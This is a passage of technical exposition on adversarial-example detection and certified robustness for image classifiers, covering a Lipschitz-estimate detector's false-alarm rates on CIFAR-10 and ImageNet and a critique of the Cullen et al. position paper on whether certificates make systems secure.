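An attacker can force even a perfect detector of this kind to reject an image. A clean image is sure to be accepted after any attack of size ε only if its gap is above 2√2Lε, twice the cutoff. The paper suggests sending rejected images to a human moderator, or bringing a self-driving car to a safe stop. These responses protect against a wrong label, but an attacker who only wants to stop the car can still do so by forcing a rejection.

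### Detection without a Lipschitz bound

For ordinary networks, the same paper estimates a Lipschitz constant for each image. The simpler of its two detectors works as follows:

1. Search within a distance ε of the received image for a change that alters the prediction.
2. Measure the predicted class's lead before the search, q, and after it, q′. If the search succeeds, q′ is zero or negative.
3. Estimate the Lipschitz constant as L′ = (q − q′)/(√2ε).
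4. Reject the image if q + q′ ≤ √2L′ε.

Substituting the estimate from step 3 into step 4 gives q + q′ ≤ q − q′, which simplifies to q′ ≤ 0. The original confidence gap q cancels out, so the detector rejects an image exactly when its own search flips the prediction.

The detector works so well against attacks because a successfully attacked image lies within ε of the clean original, which has a different prediction. A good enough search will therefore always find a change in prediction. But the search also changes the prediction for fragile clean images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejected every attacked image, along with 29.5% of clean images at an L2 limit of 0.1 and 92.7% at a limit of 0.5. On an adversarially trained network of the same type, it rejected 29.8% of clean images at 0.5 and still caught 98.4% of attacks.

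A better search would cause more false alarms. On ImageNet, the detector used a ten-step search and rejected 54.8% of clean images at a limit of 1.0, while a separate 100-step attack of the same size succeeded on 70.3% of images. The shorter search evidently missed many possible flips. As Ngnawé and colleagues note, Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that detecting attacks is essentially as hard as resisting them.

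The paper calls a detection certified if L′ is at least as large as the constant needed to explain the change from the clean image to the attacked one. At a limit of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 76.4% of successful attacks met this condition. Checking it requires the clean image, which a deployed system doesn't have, so a user can't tell whether a particular decision is a certified detection.

Another attack in the paper aims for a large gap in the wrong class. It reduced the certified share to 9.0%, but the share rose to 98.0% when the detector searched more thoroughly. None of these attacks escaped detection on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, up to 2.8% of attempts both changed the prediction and escaped detection. The attack didn't try to make the detector's search fail, for example by finding a place where the gradient vanishes. That would be a more demanding test, because detection depends entirely on the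 search.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make deployed models secure, and may even harm security. Their main argument is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction, whether or not the current prediction is right. An attacked image can therefore have a certificate for the wrong label. A classifier that gave every input the same class with the same confidence would have a certificate for every input but be useless. They conclude that we can't tell from a certificate whether someone has attacked an image.

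That conclusion is too strong if we know the largest change an attacker can make. Suppose the limit is ε and the image we receive has a certified radius above ε. Every image within ε of it, including the clean original, then gets the same prediction, so the attack can't have changed the prediction. Someone may still have altered the image, and the prediction may have been wrong from the start.

Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant against an attacker with a known limit. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can know that limit in practice. An attacker who ignores the limit and makes a change of size 3 may push the image so far into the wrong class that the altered image has a certified radius of 1. No property of the network can rule this out. The limit has to come from the setting, such as how much a person could alter a file or a road sign before somebody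 noticed.

They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend limiting access to trusted users. A defender of certificates can reply that the proof holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the network. Extra information may make attacks outside the certified radius easier, but it can't shrink the radius. The radius is also hard to keep secret with a Lipschitz network, because anyone who knows the Lipschitz constant and sees the logits can calculate it.

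The objection about norms is harder to answer. An L2 certificate of radius r guarantees protection against L-infinity changes only up to r/√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55, so BRONet's L2 radius of 36/255 becomes an L-infinity radius of only 0.65/255. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can move it a long way in either norm, even when a person would hardly notice. Designers can build certificates for other kinds of change, but an attacker can still use any kind the certificates don't cover.

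Cullen and colleagues argue that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate. This doesn't fit Lipschitz networks well, because a large confidence gap in these networks proves stability, while a small one is inconclusive.

Their last concern is that calling a certificate a "guarantee" may lead organisations to neglect other protections, a problem they call security theatre. They agree that partial protection is better than none, but expect overconfidence to be a serious problem. They compare certificates with privacy guarantees but cite no study of organisations that have deployed certified models, so their worry is still a prediction. More precise claims would reduce the risk. A precise claim for BRONet would be that it classifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and provably keeps those predictions under L2 changes smaller than 36/255. A buyer could then see that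 nearly three images in ten have no such protection, and that the proof covers only very small changes.
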